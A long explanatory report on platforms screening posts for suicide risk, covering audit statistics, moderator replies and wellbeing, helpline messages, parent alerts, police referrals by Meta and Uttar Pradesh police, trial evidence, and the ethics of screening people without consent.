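At 95% confidence, the highest plausible rate is the one that makes this chance 5%. For large samples, that rate is about 3 divided by the number of posts, so with 3,000 posts it is about 1 in 1,000.

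On a platform with a million posts a day, nearly all of them unflagged, the audit can't rule out almost 1,000 missed suicidal posts a day. If the base rate is 1 in 1,000, that is about the total number of suicidal posts, so the result barely rules out a classifier that misses every one.

If screening misses 150 suicidal posts a day, as projected from the RallyPoint results, an audit of 3,000 posts would still have about a 63% chance of finding none. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, or about 100 missed posts a day, an audit would have to cover 30,000 posts and find no suicidal ones. Reading them at a minute each would take 500 hours.

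The limit also assumes that the auditors recognise every suicidal post. If they recognise 80% and find none in 3,000 posts, the audit shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 800. A company can spread the audit over several weeks, as long as the classifier, the threshold and the way people post don't change much in that time.

Auditors can learn more from the same effort by concentrating on posts just below the threshold. If 50,000 posts a day score between 0.60 and 0.75, and a random sample of 3,000 contains no suicidal posts, the platform is probably missing fewer than 50 a day in that range. Sampling only this range would miss veiled posts with very low scores, so auditors should still draw some of the sample from all unflagged posts.

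### How to reply to a suicidal post

Once a moderator decides that a post needs a response, the wording matters to the person who receives it. *Understanding the Needs of Moderators in Online Mental Health Forums* (Robinson, Booth and colleagues, 2025), which draws on nine papers, 18 interviews and five training manuals, advises moderators to reply promptly, especially to new members and to posts that suggest risk, and to ask open questions if the situation is unclear. Moderators should also have an up-to-date list of services to suggest.

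Marshall, Caton and colleagues (2026), in *Design Guidelines for Online Health Forums*, recommend deciding in advance how to respond to different levels of concern:

| Concern | Response |
|---|---|
| Low | An empathetic reply |
| Medium | More focused support, such as a direct message or details of a service |
| High, including when someone feels unsafe | The forum's written procedure for managing risk |

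The procedure should state when to give a helpline number and when to offer a call from a mental health professional. Marshall and colleagues also suggest language that leaves people a choice, such as "you might want to consider" instead of "you must", unless firmness is needed to keep the community safe. If moderators remove a post, they should explain why. A forum that doesn't allow discussion of suicide should direct people to a service that does.

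A reply to Dana might be: "I saw your post and wondered how you're doing tonight. What's been going on?" It could then mention a helpline she can contact at any hour. This invites her to explain without assuming that she is suicidal, and gives her somewhere to turn if she is.

IFTAS, a non-profit that supports moderators of independent online communities, urges great caution before contacting the police, because their involvement can put the person in more danger. It also tells moderators never to press someone for a name, address or location to alert emergency services. This limits what moderators can do in an emergency, but someone who asked for support may stop replying if questioned about their address.

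Some services collect emergency contacts when people join, so that staff don't have to ask during a crisis. Marshall and colleagues describe a forum for suicidal young people that did this and also automatically blocked conversations about suicide. Some members found the precautions reassuring, while others felt the restrictions on discussion added to stigma.

This guidance comes mostly from British mental health forums, where moderators talk to members. It is based on experience and interviews, not on trials comparing how people fared after different replies. On a large platform, the moderator may only get to choose which prepared message to send, so whoever writes those messages needs the guidance too.

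### Moderators' distress and what helps

Reading distressing posts all day can harm moderators. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and about 34% had scores associated with clinical depression. The moderators' average distress score was 10.7 out of 40, compared with 4.7 in an earlier general-population sample.

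Moderators who saw distressing material every day averaged 16.9, while those who saw it weekly or monthly averaged 12.7. The survey can't show that the material caused the difference, and it wasn't specific to suicide. The most common harmful material was hate speech, which 77% of the moderators had seen.

Moderators who used the company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (trauma from exposure to other people's suffering), but not significantly less general distress. Most moderators said the services made them feel heard or valued, and 40% thought the services had improved their mental health. Those who worried about confidentiality were considerably more distressed than those who didn't. Distress may make people worry more about privacy, but employers still have good reason to keep counselling records from managers.

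Robinson and colleagues recommend warning applicants about distressing material and letting new moderators observe experienced ones before they work alone. After that, moderators need regular supervision and colleagues to discuss hard decisions with. Managers should also tell them that they can offer support but can't control what someone does next. Marshall and colleagues also recommend a conversation after each shift, and say that volunteers should have the same access to support as paid staff.

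Such support may improve decisions as well as wellbeing. Robinson and colleagues found that repeated exposure can desensitise moderators, and a moderator who no longer reacts to distressing posts might clear one that needed a reply. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* recommends breaks and rotation between different kinds of content, which could help. But moderators who rotate too often may not get enough practice with suicidal posts to judge them well, so a platform might do better to rotate a small trained team than to spread the flags across its whole workforce.

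## What happens to the person whose post is flagged?

Many people never learn that a platform flagged their post. Others see an offer of help, and a small minority get a visit from the police. The table lists the main responses, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Response | Usual trigger | Who decides | What a wrong flag costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline message | A worrying post or search | Software or a moderator | A moment's irritation |
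| Message from a person | A post that seems to need an answer | A moderator, or software that sends an opening message | Some embarrassment, and staff time |
| Hiding or removing the post | A breach of the rules, or content unsuitable for teenagers | Mostly software | The author loses readers who might have helped |
| Alert to a parent | Repeated searches, or a worrying chat | Software, with a reviewer for chats | A frightened parent and a teenager's privacy |
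| Call to emergency services | Apparent imminent danger | Trained reviewers | A police visit, sometimes a forced trip to hospital |

### Helpline messages

A platform can send a helpline message on weak evidence because the message does so little harm. A student researching an essay about suicide, for example, can ignore the phone number. How much good these messages do is less clear. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* found no published data on whether the helpline numbers Google shows above suicide-related search results lead more people to call.

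Two randomised trials have tested ways to make such messages more persuasive. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock studied Koko, an anonymous peer-support app for people in stressful situations. In 2017, Koko's classifiers and moderators identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis, and the app showed all of them a list of crisis services.

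The app also asked half of these users, chosen at random, how likely they were to use the services. Only 22% said "very likely". Those who didn't could tap on common worries and read short answers, for example that under 1% of helpline calls lead to police visits or similar rescues. Several hours later, 48.9% of those who got this extra help said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of those who saw only the list.

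Only 41% of the users answered the follow-up questions. If none of the others used a service, then about 20.5% of those who got the extra help used one, compared with about 16.1% of those who didn't. That is one more person using a service for every 23 who got the extra help. One of the researchers also co-founded Koko.

Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, tested a similar approach with visitors to the Dutch suicide prevention helpline's website. Their self-tests showed severe suicidal thoughts, but they were reluctant to contact the helpline. Half got a message tailored to their reason for reluctance, and half got general advice. Among those who finished the trial, 33.1% of the tailored-message group and 35.7% of the general-advice group clicked the link to the helpline, a difference that chance could easily explain.

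The tailored message did make people say they were slightly more likely to contact the helpline later. That is a reason to be cautious about the Koko result, which relied entirely on what users said they had done. But the Dutch trial recorded only immediate clicks, so some people may have called the next day.

The Koko trial also shows how a flag can describe a post accurately even when the person who wrote it is not in crisis. Trained readers agreed with about 90% of the classifiers' crisis flags. When the app asked the 1,580 users, 18% said they weren't in crisis and 17% said they had written about someone else. Some of these answers may have been untrue, because about 41% of the people who denied being in crisis and answered the follow-up said they had since used a crisis service.

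### A message from a person

The largest test of unrequested messages took place on the Chinese platform Weibo. In *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) screened comments under the last post of a woman who died by suicide in 2012, where many people write about their own suicidal thoughts. Over a year, the study's classifier flagged 24,727 of 387,823 comments.

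The researchers sent direct messages to all 12,486 people who had written the flagged comments. Each message offered sympathy, details of hospitals and helplines, and the chance to talk to a counsellor. About 44% responded. Of the 1,403 who gave valid answers to a questionnaire, 90% reported suicidal thoughts and about half had never sought help for them.

The researchers report that 69% of these 1,403 people found the approach acceptable, but they counted the midpoint of a seven-point scale as acceptance. The 968 people who accepted it were only about 8% of those contacted, and nobody knows how many of the others resented the message.

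In the month after talking to the counsellors, users used fewer words about death and more about the future. This is weak evidence that the counselling helped, because the classifier had flagged them when they were writing about suicide. Many would probably have written about it less a month later anyway.

An offer of help can also fail or do harm. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, in *Effect of offering care management or online dialectical behavior therapy skills training*, randomly assigned 18,882 American outpatients who reported frequent suicidal thoughts to usual care or one of two outreach programmes. One programme helped patients to stay in treatment, and the other provided online training in skills for coping with strong emotions.

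Over 18 months, the first programme did not significantly reduce self-harm, and the rate of self-harm was 29% higher among patients offered the skills training than among those given usual care. According to Psychiatric News (2022), the researchers conclude that these low-intensity programmes were no better than usual care, but they do not see this as an argument against identifying people at risk. The patients were already in contact with a health service, so the result may not apply to someone like Dana, but it is a good reason to test a friendly message before sending it to millions of people.

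A French trial may provide better evidence. *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation* (Morgiève, Leloup and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to compare professional contact over social media with a list of resources. The design came out in April, and the trial has no results yet.

### Hiding or removing the post

Platforms hide far more posts than they refer to the police. In three months of 2019, Facebook removed or put a warning screen over more than 1.5 million pieces of content about suicide or self-injury, according to Fortune (2019). Facebook found 95% of them before any user reported them. Instagram removed or screened more than 800,000.

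These measures protect readers but sometimes disadvantage the author. According to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), Instagram hides posts about people's own struggles with suicide or self-harm from teenagers, even those who follow the author. If Dana were 16, the friends most likely to ring her might never see her post. The classifier would also not have their comments, which Facebook once called part of its strongest signal.

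A wrong flag could have the same effect on a post about recovery. The author might conclude that the platform considers the subject shameful.

### An alert to a parent

Meta alerts parents who use its supervision tools when their teenager makes enough of certain searches within a short time, but it doesn't publish how many searches or how short a time. These searches include phrases suggesting that the teenager wants to self-harm, but also the words "suicide" and "self-harm", so a teenager who is worried about a friend could set off an alert. Meta acknowledges that too many unnecessary alerts would make parents take them less seriously.

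The chat alerts, which began in July 2026, cover conversations with Meta AI in which a teenager clearly refers to hurting themselves, even subtly. Meta has a person read every flagged chat and alerts the parent in ambiguous cases. The alerts started in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and Meta plans to extend them worldwide by the end of the year.

An invented example shows the effect of the rule about ambiguous chats. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 flagged chats and judge 100 clearly worrying, 300 ambiguous and 600 harmless. Suppose also that 90 of the clearly worrying chats and 60 of the ambiguous ones come from teenagers who are really at risk.

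| Rule | Alerts sent | Correct alerts | False alarms | Teenagers at risk whose parents hear nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases only | 100 | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| Clear and ambiguous cases | 400 | 150 | 250 | 0 |

Meta's rule is reasonable if a false alarm leads to an awkward but kind conversation, but harder to defend if the parent gets angry or takes away the teenager's phone. Even a correct alert can do harm if the parent is causing the distress, and Meta mentions no exception for such families.

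The alerts also miss every teenager whose parents haven't enrolled in supervision. In Ortutay (2026), *As Meta battles addiction claims in court*, Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay accuses Meta of shifting the burden to parents instead of fixing its products. His criticism seems right about coverage, because the parents of teenagers with the least support at home are probably less likely to use these tools.

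### How often Meta calls the emergency services

The people who review Facebook's most urgent cases have experience in law enforcement and crisis response, according to The New York Times' *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018). Meta already contacts the emergency services about posts, and it is now building a way to do the same for adults' and teenagers' chats with Meta AI.

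The company has published several counts over the years, but they cover different things.

| Period | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About a month, to November 2017 | Over 100 wellness checks | Cases that Facebook's software found |
| 2017 to September 2018 | Over 1,000 wellness checks | Cases that Facebook's software found |
| About a year, to late 2018 | About 3,500 reports | Cases that Facebook's software found, outside Europe |
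| 2025 | Over 19,000 referrals | Facebook and Instagram, worldwide |

Rosen and Card gave the two earliest counts, and MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* gave the third. All three counts exclude cases that began with a user's report. Meta doesn't limit the 2025 figure this way, so that figure probably includes those cases. It also covers Instagram.

The figures therefore do not show that software now sends the police to 19 times as many people as in 2018. "Over 1,000" was also a low estimate by then, since Davis, Facebook's head of safety, had given the same number for a count that ended in March, probably of the same year. The later figures work out to about ten reports a day in 2018 and 52 referrals a day in 2025. A referral may not lead to a check, because the police can fail to find the person.

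### What happens when the police arrive

The New York Times obtained four American police reports about calls from Facebook. In one case, in Rock Hill, South Carolina, a man was streaming a suicide attempt. Two other people had called the police but couldn't say where he was. Facebook's representative described the street in the video and gave the coordinates of his phone. Officers found him and took him to a hospital.

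In two other cases, Facebook called after officers had already reached the person. In Mashpee, Massachusetts, another police department warned officers about a man's livestream. They reached him minutes later, but he had no pulse. Facebook called about 53 minutes after the warning. In Macon, Georgia, officers found a teenager, who survived. Both cases date from 2017, before Facebook expanded its automated screening, so they may be poor evidence of its speed today.

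In the fourth case, an Ohio officer found a woman who had posted that she intended to kill herself. She denied having suicidal thoughts, but the officer still thought she might harm herself and told her she had to go to a hospital, either voluntarily or in custody. She had no choice about going, whether she was telling the truth or hiding her intentions from a stranger with the power to detain her.

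Police can also visit someone whose post was misread. The Ringer's *The New Era of Suicide Prevention* (2017) describes a woman from Toronto who posted song lyrics on Facebook while staying in New York. An acquaintance reported the post, and police came to her hotel room, took away sharp objects and stayed for two hours. A person made that mistake, but lyrics are also a common cause of false flags from software.

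The most detailed recent reporting comes from Uttar Pradesh, India, where police have received alerts from Meta since 2022. Srivastava (2026) reports in *Meta Flagged A Suicide Post. Police Had Minutes To Save The Man* that officers usually get a phone number linked to the account, trace its registration and location, and try to arrive within 15 minutes. In one case, they found a 22-year-old man within minutes of the alert, while his parents did not know anything was wrong.

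One officer who sat down with a man whose post had been flagged had no procedure for counselling. He talked about life's ups and downs, told stories of cricketers who had struggled early in their careers, and gently warned the man about legal consequences. He also asked the man's parents not to scold him. Another officer had to show a 19-year-old's video to villagers to find out where he lived. That may have saved him, but it also exposed his crisis to his neighbours.

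In another case, police went door to door with a student's photograph, and her neighbours learned about a suicide attempt she hadn't made. She told the police she had posted her video only to get views, and they counselled her for more than an hour.

Officers in one town checked on a young woman the next day and in the days after. The state does not routinely follow up in this way, though the police are discussing telephone counselling with UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. Samir Parikh, a psychiatrist who has worked with Meta, calls the officers' work psychological first aid, which is useful only if people can then reach expert care. Many cannot, because India has fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people.

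Police violence is one of the gravest risks of a visit, though none of these accounts describes it. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention*, by Mason Marks, a doctor and health law scholar, lists violent confrontations with police, unnecessary confinement and an increased risk of suicide among the possible harms. The danger depends on who answers the call, whether they carry guns and how they perceive the person.

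Race can influence the decision to send police. In the experiment by Adam and colleagues, biased recommendations made participants more likely to send police to Black and Muslim men in a mental health emergency. Meta's total of 19,000 referrals is not broken down by race or country, so outsiders cannot tell whether some groups get more of the resulting visits or are harmed more by them.

### Have the alerts saved lives?

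Meta says that its referrals "have saved lives". This is probably true, since the man in Rock Hill might well have died if Facebook hadn't located him. But Facebook told The New York Times in 2018 that, for privacy reasons, it did not track what happened after its calls to the police. Unless that has changed, Meta cannot say how many lives its referrals have saved or how many people they have harmed.

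Police in Uttar Pradesh say they saved 1,315 lives between January 2023 and late August 2025, according to The Week's *UP cops foil college student's suicide bid in 16 mins* (2025). Srivastava reports that by November 2025 they were claiming to have prevented 1,597 suicide attempts. The Tribune gives their total up to May 2026 as 3,011 lives saved.

The police therefore added about 1,400 rescues in six months, nearly as many as in the previous 35 months. Suicide attempts are unlikely to have become five times as common, so the police probably received many more alerts or changed how they counted. An earlier report, Knocksense's *From alerts to action*, listed 1,024 lives saved from almost 1,200 alerts. That is about 85% of alerts, so the police seem to count almost everyone they reach as a life saved.

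Counting everyone the police visit as a life saved greatly overstates the benefit, because many people who post about suicide do not go on to attempt it, and most attempts are not fatal. Suppose police visit 1,000 people, and 300 of them have started an attempt or are about to. Without the visits, 30 of those 300 would have died, and police arrive in time to save 20 of them. Saving 20 lives would be a great achievement, but counting all 1,000 people would make it look 50 times larger.

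Tree Hole Action, a Chinese volunteer project, reports that it has prevented 3,629 "potential suicides", a figure repeated in *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Strategies for Assessing Suicidal Behavior and Mental Illness*. The figure doesn't show how many people would have died without the project.

A fair test would compare people who got a visit with similar people who didn't. A company could not ethically choose at random which people in obvious danger get a visit, but its reviewers must often face close decisions. Researchers could compare, for example, 5,000 people whom reviewers narrowly decided to refer with 5,000 whom they narrowly decided not to.

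If 1% of the second group died by suicide within a year and visits cut that risk by a fifth, the researchers would see 40 deaths instead of 50. Chance could easily produce that difference. Suicide attempts would be easier to study. If 10% of the second group made an attempt, the same reduction would mean 400 people instead of 500, which would be hard to explain by chance. The researchers would need health records for both groups, which raises questions about consent.

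The study could also show whether police visits make some people worse. Facebook's critics told The New York Times that a visit might provoke the suicide it was meant to prevent, and counting rescues would not show this.

### Do people stop talking openly?

Marks warned in MPR News that people who fear a visit from the police may stop talking honestly about suicide on Facebook. Friends would then lose the chance to notice that someone is in trouble, and classifiers could not detect it either.

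The best available evidence is indirect. When Koko asked users why they were unlikely to contact a crisis service, 42.5% chose "Don't want police called", second only to "I just want to chat" at 53.1%. Jaroszewski and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which 40% of suicidal callers to crisis lines said they feared being hospitalised. In the Dutch trial, about 11% of participants were afraid other people would find out.

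These answers show that fear of the consequences keeps some people from seeking help, but not that people write fewer honest posts because a platform screens them. The Koko users in the study had all just posted about a crisis, so the study missed anyone whom fear had kept from posting there.

The fall in words about death on Weibo may mean that people felt better, as Liu and colleagues believe, or that they were hiding how they felt. They had just learned that strangers were reading their comments, and some may have moved their darkest thoughts to a private account, which would have produced the same fall in public posts.

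Researchers could measure silencing by asking people what they would post, explaining how screening works, and then asking again. They could also compare how often people wrote about suicide in countries that got Facebook's system in 2017 and in the European Union, which didn't. If people did become more guarded, screening would also get harder, because sincere posts would be rarer and more often veiled, like Dana's.

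Davis told MPR News that publishing too much detail could help people game the system, but a platform can reassure people without explaining its classifier. Koko, for example, told its users how rarely a call to a helpline ends in a police visit. Meta could similarly publish the share of flagged posts that lead to a call to emergency services, so that people like Dana could judge the risk before they write.

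## May a platform screen people who have not asked for it?

Screening Dana's post without asking her is fairly easy to defend if the worst result is an unwanted helpline number, but much harder if the police may come to her home. Most critics of screening agree that suicidal people should get help. They object to an advertising company looking for those people in secret, on terms that users can't refuse.

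### The case for screening

In 2019, suicide was the fourth leading cause of death worldwide among people aged 15 to 29, according to Halsband and Heinrichs (2022) in *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence*. They add that young people often hide suicidal thoughts from medical staff but write about them online. Orr, van Kessel and Parry (2023), in *Ethical Suicide Prevention in an Artificial Intelligence Driven Society*, cite research in which only about a third of people who died by suicide had used mental health services in the previous year. A platform may therefore notice people whom no clinician is treating.

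Mistakenly offering someone help is also a small burden on them. Even at a precision of 2%, where 49 of every 50 helpline messages would go to people flagged by mistake, those people would only have to scroll past the message.

Many suicidal people are ambivalent. Orr and colleagues describe suicidal intent as at times "mixed, changing and ambiguous". *16,648 reasons to live instead of dying by suicide* (Resnik, Resnik and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the reasons that formerly suicidal people gave for staying alive. If Dana is torn, a helpline number lets her act on her wish for help. Her ambivalence is a weaker reason to send police, because she may want to talk to someone and still not want an officer in her home.

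Defenders of screening also point out that many posts are public, so the classifier processes nothing that a stranger couldn't read. This is truer of Twitter than of Facebook. In *Public Opinions on Using Social Media Content to Identify Users With Depression*, Ford, Curlewis and colleagues (2019) asked 183 British social media users about the audience for their Facebook posts. 12% said they described their state of mind publicly, while 75% said they did so for friends only.

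Pawson, Muriello and colleagues (2018), writing as Facebook's own team, set out their reasoning in *Ethics and artificial intelligence*. Experts had advised them that one of the best ways to prevent suicide is for people in distress to hear from those who care about them. Because Facebook already connects such people, the team saw the company as unusually well placed to help, but had to weigh that against privacy. According to Kennedy and Ramirez, in *Suicide, Social Media, and Artificial Intelligence*, one compromise was to score only the post and the reactions to it, leaving out information tied to the individual user even where it might predict suicide risk.

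That choice kept Facebook from building a risk profile of Dana. It also made mistakes more likely, because her earlier posts about the school fair could have shown what she was tired of.

### The case against screening

Dana agreed to Facebook's terms when she joined, but Halsband and Heinrichs argue that accepting general terms doesn't make every later use of a person's data acceptable. She also can't refuse the screening. When Facebook expanded it in 2017, Mark Brown pointed out in Mental Health Today that users had no way to opt out. A user who objected could only stop posting about how they felt, or leave.

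Screening also creates information that Dana never shared. She wrote twelve words about being tired, and the company now holds a guess about her mental health. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention*, by Mason Marks, lists the transfer of such data to advertisers and data brokers among the risks. Participants in the survey by Ford and colleagues had similar fears, and some worried about their insurance or credit ratings. These fears concern what a company could do and aren't evidence that Meta has sold suicide flags. But a company that makes money from targeted advertisements has an obvious use for knowing who is unhappy, and outsiders can't easily check that it doesn't use the flags this way.

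Screening people who have not asked for it may be worthwhile if it finds many people in danger, but it is hard to excuse if it finds almost nobody. This is harder to judge when a platform keeps its accuracy secret. Gelblum (2019), in *How Facebook compromises users’ privacy with AI identifying suicide risk*, reported on work by Ian Barnett and John Torous, who raised concerns about the ethics and transparency of using consumers' data in this way. They wanted Facebook to disclose more and to meet the standards of public health work. A hospital testing a similar classifier on American patients would normally need an ethics committee's approval, but a social media company can test one on its users without that approval.

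Sebastian Laacke and colleagues argued in 2021 that medicine's usual idea of patient autonomy does not fully cover software that looks for depression on social media. That idea assumes a patient who has come to a doctor and can accept or refuse what the doctor proposes. The software reaches people before they have any contact with a health service, and perhaps before they think of themselves as ill. The researchers therefore proposed a broader idea, "health-related digital autonomy". In Dana's case, it would matter whether she knew about the screening and could control what the platform did with the result, as well as whether she could decline treatment.

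### Samaritans Radar

A well-known dispute over consent to screening concerned Samaritans Radar, a free app for Twitter users who wanted to look out for their friends. The British suicide prevention charity Samaritans launched it on 29 October 2014 and suspended it nine days later. The app searched the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed for worrying words and phrases. The Independent's *Samaritans suspends app amidst fears it could be used to troll* gives "help me" and "hate myself" as examples. When the app found a match, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on offering support.

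Samaritans (2014) called its Radar app an "online safety net" that would give people a second chance to see a tweet they had missed. Joe Ferns, the charity's policy director, argued that ignoring suicide risked driving discussion of it underground. Twitter also welcomed the app. But neither the charity nor Twitter asked the people whose tweets the app would search, or told them when a subscriber started monitoring them.

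Some of the strongest objections came from people with mental health problems who used Twitter to talk to each other. They feared that users would censor themselves, the outcome Ferns had hoped to prevent. Others pointed out that a bully could subscribe as easily as a friend and get an email whenever a victim was at their lowest. A petition against the app gathered more than 1,200 signatures. According to Information Rights and Wrongs' *Samaritans cannot deny being data controller for #samaritansradar* (2014), the legal scholar Paul Bernal thought the threat that vulnerable people felt from the app was the central issue, more than privacy or data protection.

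Samaritans replied that the app read only public tweets. Anyone could also opt out by sending the charity a direct message, according to ITPro's *The Samaritans defend Twitter-monitoring app in face of privacy backlash*. But to do so, people had to know about the app and contact a suicide charity.

The charity suspended Radar on 7 November, apologised a week later and closed it permanently in March 2015, deleting its data. By then the UK's privacy regulator had concluded that the app probably broke data protection law. Its letter, which Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015) prints in full, also explains why an app may not freely use a tweet just because it is public. People take an email from Samaritans seriously, so a friend who receives one will read the tweet differently from someone who scrolls past it. The app also counted how often it had flagged each person.

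The letter cites media reports that only 4% of alerts were genuine, which would mean 24 false alarms for each correct one. Samaritans had tested the app on many people, but most were connected to the project and many wanted it to succeed. A trial with people who tweeted about their own mental health would probably have revealed the objections before the launch.

Facebook's system avoids Radar's worst flaw, because its alerts go to trained staff and not to any follower who signs up. It is more intrusive in other ways, since unlike Radar it can lead to a call to the police, and it lacks even the poor opt-out that Radar offered. The regulator knew of no complaint showing that Radar had harmed anyone in its short life, so the case is better evidence of how people feel about secret monitoring than of the harm it does.

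### Is a company obliged, or even entitled, to help?

Halsband and Heinrichs test Facebook's position by comparing it with two invented cases. In one, Alice comes across a stranger, Bob, who is about to end his life. Almost everyone would say that she must try to help him. The reasons match five conditions for a duty of rescue, taken from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook on medical ethics:

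1. Someone is at risk of serious harm to their life, health or another basic interest.
2. The helper's action is necessary to prevent it, alone or together with others' actions.
3. The action will probably prevent it.
4. The action does not expose the helper to significant risks, costs or burdens.
5. The expected benefit outweighs any harm, cost or burden to the helper.

In the other case, Dave runs a maintenance company whose cameras sometimes happen to show a person in danger. If he sees someone in danger, he must call the emergency services, as anyone should, but he doesn't have to pay staff to watch for them. Halsband and Heinrichs think Facebook is in Dave's position. It should report an emergency it learns about, but it has no duty to search everyone's posts, because society can't expect private companies in general to bear that cost.

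The argument from cost seems weak for Facebook, which already scans posts for other reasons and can afford the reviewers. The third condition gives a better reason to doubt that Facebook has a duty to screen, because nobody has published good evidence that flagging posts prevents suicides, and a company can hardly have a duty to do something that may not work.

Halsband and Heinrichs also reject the idea that, if Facebook has no duty to screen, it might deserve praise for doing so. They imagine that Dave buys better cameras, has staff watch them day and night, and goes out to people in danger himself instead of calling for help. He means well, but he is handling some of the most private moments of people's lives without a rescue worker's training or duty of confidentiality. Before praising him, we should ask whether he is entitled to do this.

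The two philosophers think that using AI to find people at risk could save many lives, and that a company such as Facebook may do it under certain conditions. Independent experts must be able to test how well the system works, including whether it makes more mistakes about minorities. The company could show its methods to a public authority in confidence, as drug makers do. Its reviewers must keep the names of flagged users secret. Users should also explicitly agree that the company may contact emergency services if it thinks they are in imminent danger.

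That last condition would achieve little if it only added a paragraph to the terms and conditions, which people must accept to use the site. The demand for independent testing is stronger, because testing would supply the evidence needed to settle the other arguments. Halsband and Heinrichs also say governments must create the rules under which companies can help. They consider it unacceptable for public authorities to keep such systems out, as the European Union has done with Facebook's, without offering an alternative.

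### Should every suicide be prevented?

The argument so far assumes that a suicidal person needs protection from their own wish. Halsband and Heinrichs make this explicit by limiting their case to suicidal crises caused by illness, in which a person's choice is not truly free. In a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Suicide*, Kennedy and Ramirez argue that not all suicidal wishes are like this. Their example is a terminally ill patient who judges that living on would be worse than dying. Some countries allow doctors to help such patients die, which suggests that many people find the wish understandable.

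In their view, a wish to die can be rational if the person has reasons others can understand, even if they disagree. The person must also have an accurate picture of their life, be lucid, and want something that fits their lasting values. Someone who wants to die because they wrongly think a treatable disease is fatal would not meet these conditions. A classifier can't check any of them from a single post. Facebook protects privacy by ignoring information about the individual user, but this makes it impossible to tell whether a post fits its author's values.

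Kennedy and Ramirez add that a company with users worldwide imposes one culture's view on everyone. They cite a survey in which South Korean students tended to believe suicide is predictable but that people have no right to prevent it. Opinions can also be mixed within one group. *Suicide, Stigma, and Utilizing Social Media Platforms to Gauge Public Perceptions* reports that most people in a largely young, white sample thought suicide is preventable and also supported a right to die by suicide.

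The chapter concludes that algorithmic suicide prevention is largely unethical, including helpline messages, on the grounds that they treat the wish to die as irrational. Its objection to helpline messages goes too far, because a moderator can offer Dana a phone number without judging whether her wish is rational, just as a friend can ask how she is. Someone who has thought carefully about dying can ignore the offer.

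The objection has more force against a police visit, which overrides what the person wants. Even there, a moderator with only a few words to go on can't know whether the person has thought that wish through or will feel differently by morning, and wrongly leaving the person alone can't be undone. Kennedy and Ramirez reply that "better safe than sorry" is a value that not everyone shares. They also cite a principle that when a company's interests may conflict with its users', it may steer their behaviour only if it is open about its intentions and others can monitor what it does. That principle is a good reason for Meta to publish more about its screening, which it could do while continuing to screen posts.

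### What users accept

Surveys suggest that people judge screening largely by what it leads to. Robinson, Thorn and colleagues (2023), in *The steps that young people and suicide prevention professionals think*, surveyed 43 Australians aged 17 to 25, 81% of whom had experienced self-harm or suicidality, and 23 suicide prevention professionals from several countries. The table shows how many agreed that companies should take each step.

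| Step | Young people | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI to identify users at risk | 67% | 64% |
| Use AI to send helpful resources to users at risk | 74% | 73% |
| Let users talk at once to trained staff or volunteers | 88% | 77% |
| Alert people whom the user has nominated | 86% | 59% |
| Report a livestream of suicide or self-harm to the police or emergency services | 83% | 91% |
| Report users at risk of suicide to the police, whatever the local law | 37% | 18% |

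Support for involving the authorities was high when the danger was visible and immediate, but low when a user was only "at risk". Dana's post is much closer to the second case. The professionals were even less willing than the young people to report users at risk, perhaps because they knew more about what a visit from the authorities can involve.

Among the young people, 37% agreed that companies should not use AI to detect risk and intervene at all, because doing so is unethical. But 67% of the same group wanted AI to identify users at risk, so at least two people must have agreed with both statements. They may have been confused by the questions or really uncertain. The groups were also small, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

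People who have attempted suicide seem to worry more about mistakes than about privacy. *Perceived Utility and Characterization of Personal Google Search Histories* reports what 59 people who had attempted suicide thought about using internet searches to detect suicide risk. About two-thirds thought it could be useful. More than half were concerned about accuracy, especially false alarms and their consequences, and about a third were concerned about privacy. One participant had no objection as long as armed police weren't sent to the door. However, people who join a study of their own search histories may be less protective of their privacy than others.

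Even a gentle message can have mixed effects. In 2022, Marchant, Lewis and colleagues surveyed 5,294 people in the UK, 95% of whom had a history of self-harm (*Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, 2026). They asked about the message some platforms send when another user reports a post out of concern for its author. About 66% thought the message was helpful, but 51% thought it could make someone feel isolated or lonely. Only 28% said it would make them more likely to seek help, and a fifth had ever seen one.

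About a third of the respondents had contacted a source of help a platform had suggested, but roughly half felt the suggested sources weren't relevant to them, and 80% would be more likely to accept help by text message than by phone. A platform that screens people without asking should at least offer help they might use. The respondents were mostly young women and girls, so the results are weak evidence about men.

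### Does human review protect privacy?

Platforms often mention human reviewers to reassure users. A reviewer can stop a false flag before it leads to a police visit, so no program sends officers to Dana's home on its own. But review also means that a stranger reads her post, whereas if only software scans it, no person learns anything about her.

The participants surveyed by Ford and colleagues were uncomfortable with an algorithm analysing their Facebook posts for depression, and more uncomfortable with a human doing it. They rated their comfort at 2.68 for the algorithm and 2.25 for the human, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 3 is neutral. The survey took place in 2018, during the scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, which may have lowered both scores.

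Low precision makes the problem worse. With a classifier like RallyPoint's, strangers might read the posts of 47 people who weren't suicidal to find one who was. The loss of privacy is small for public posts, larger for posts meant only for friends, and larger still for conversations with a chatbot, which the user may have expected nobody to read.

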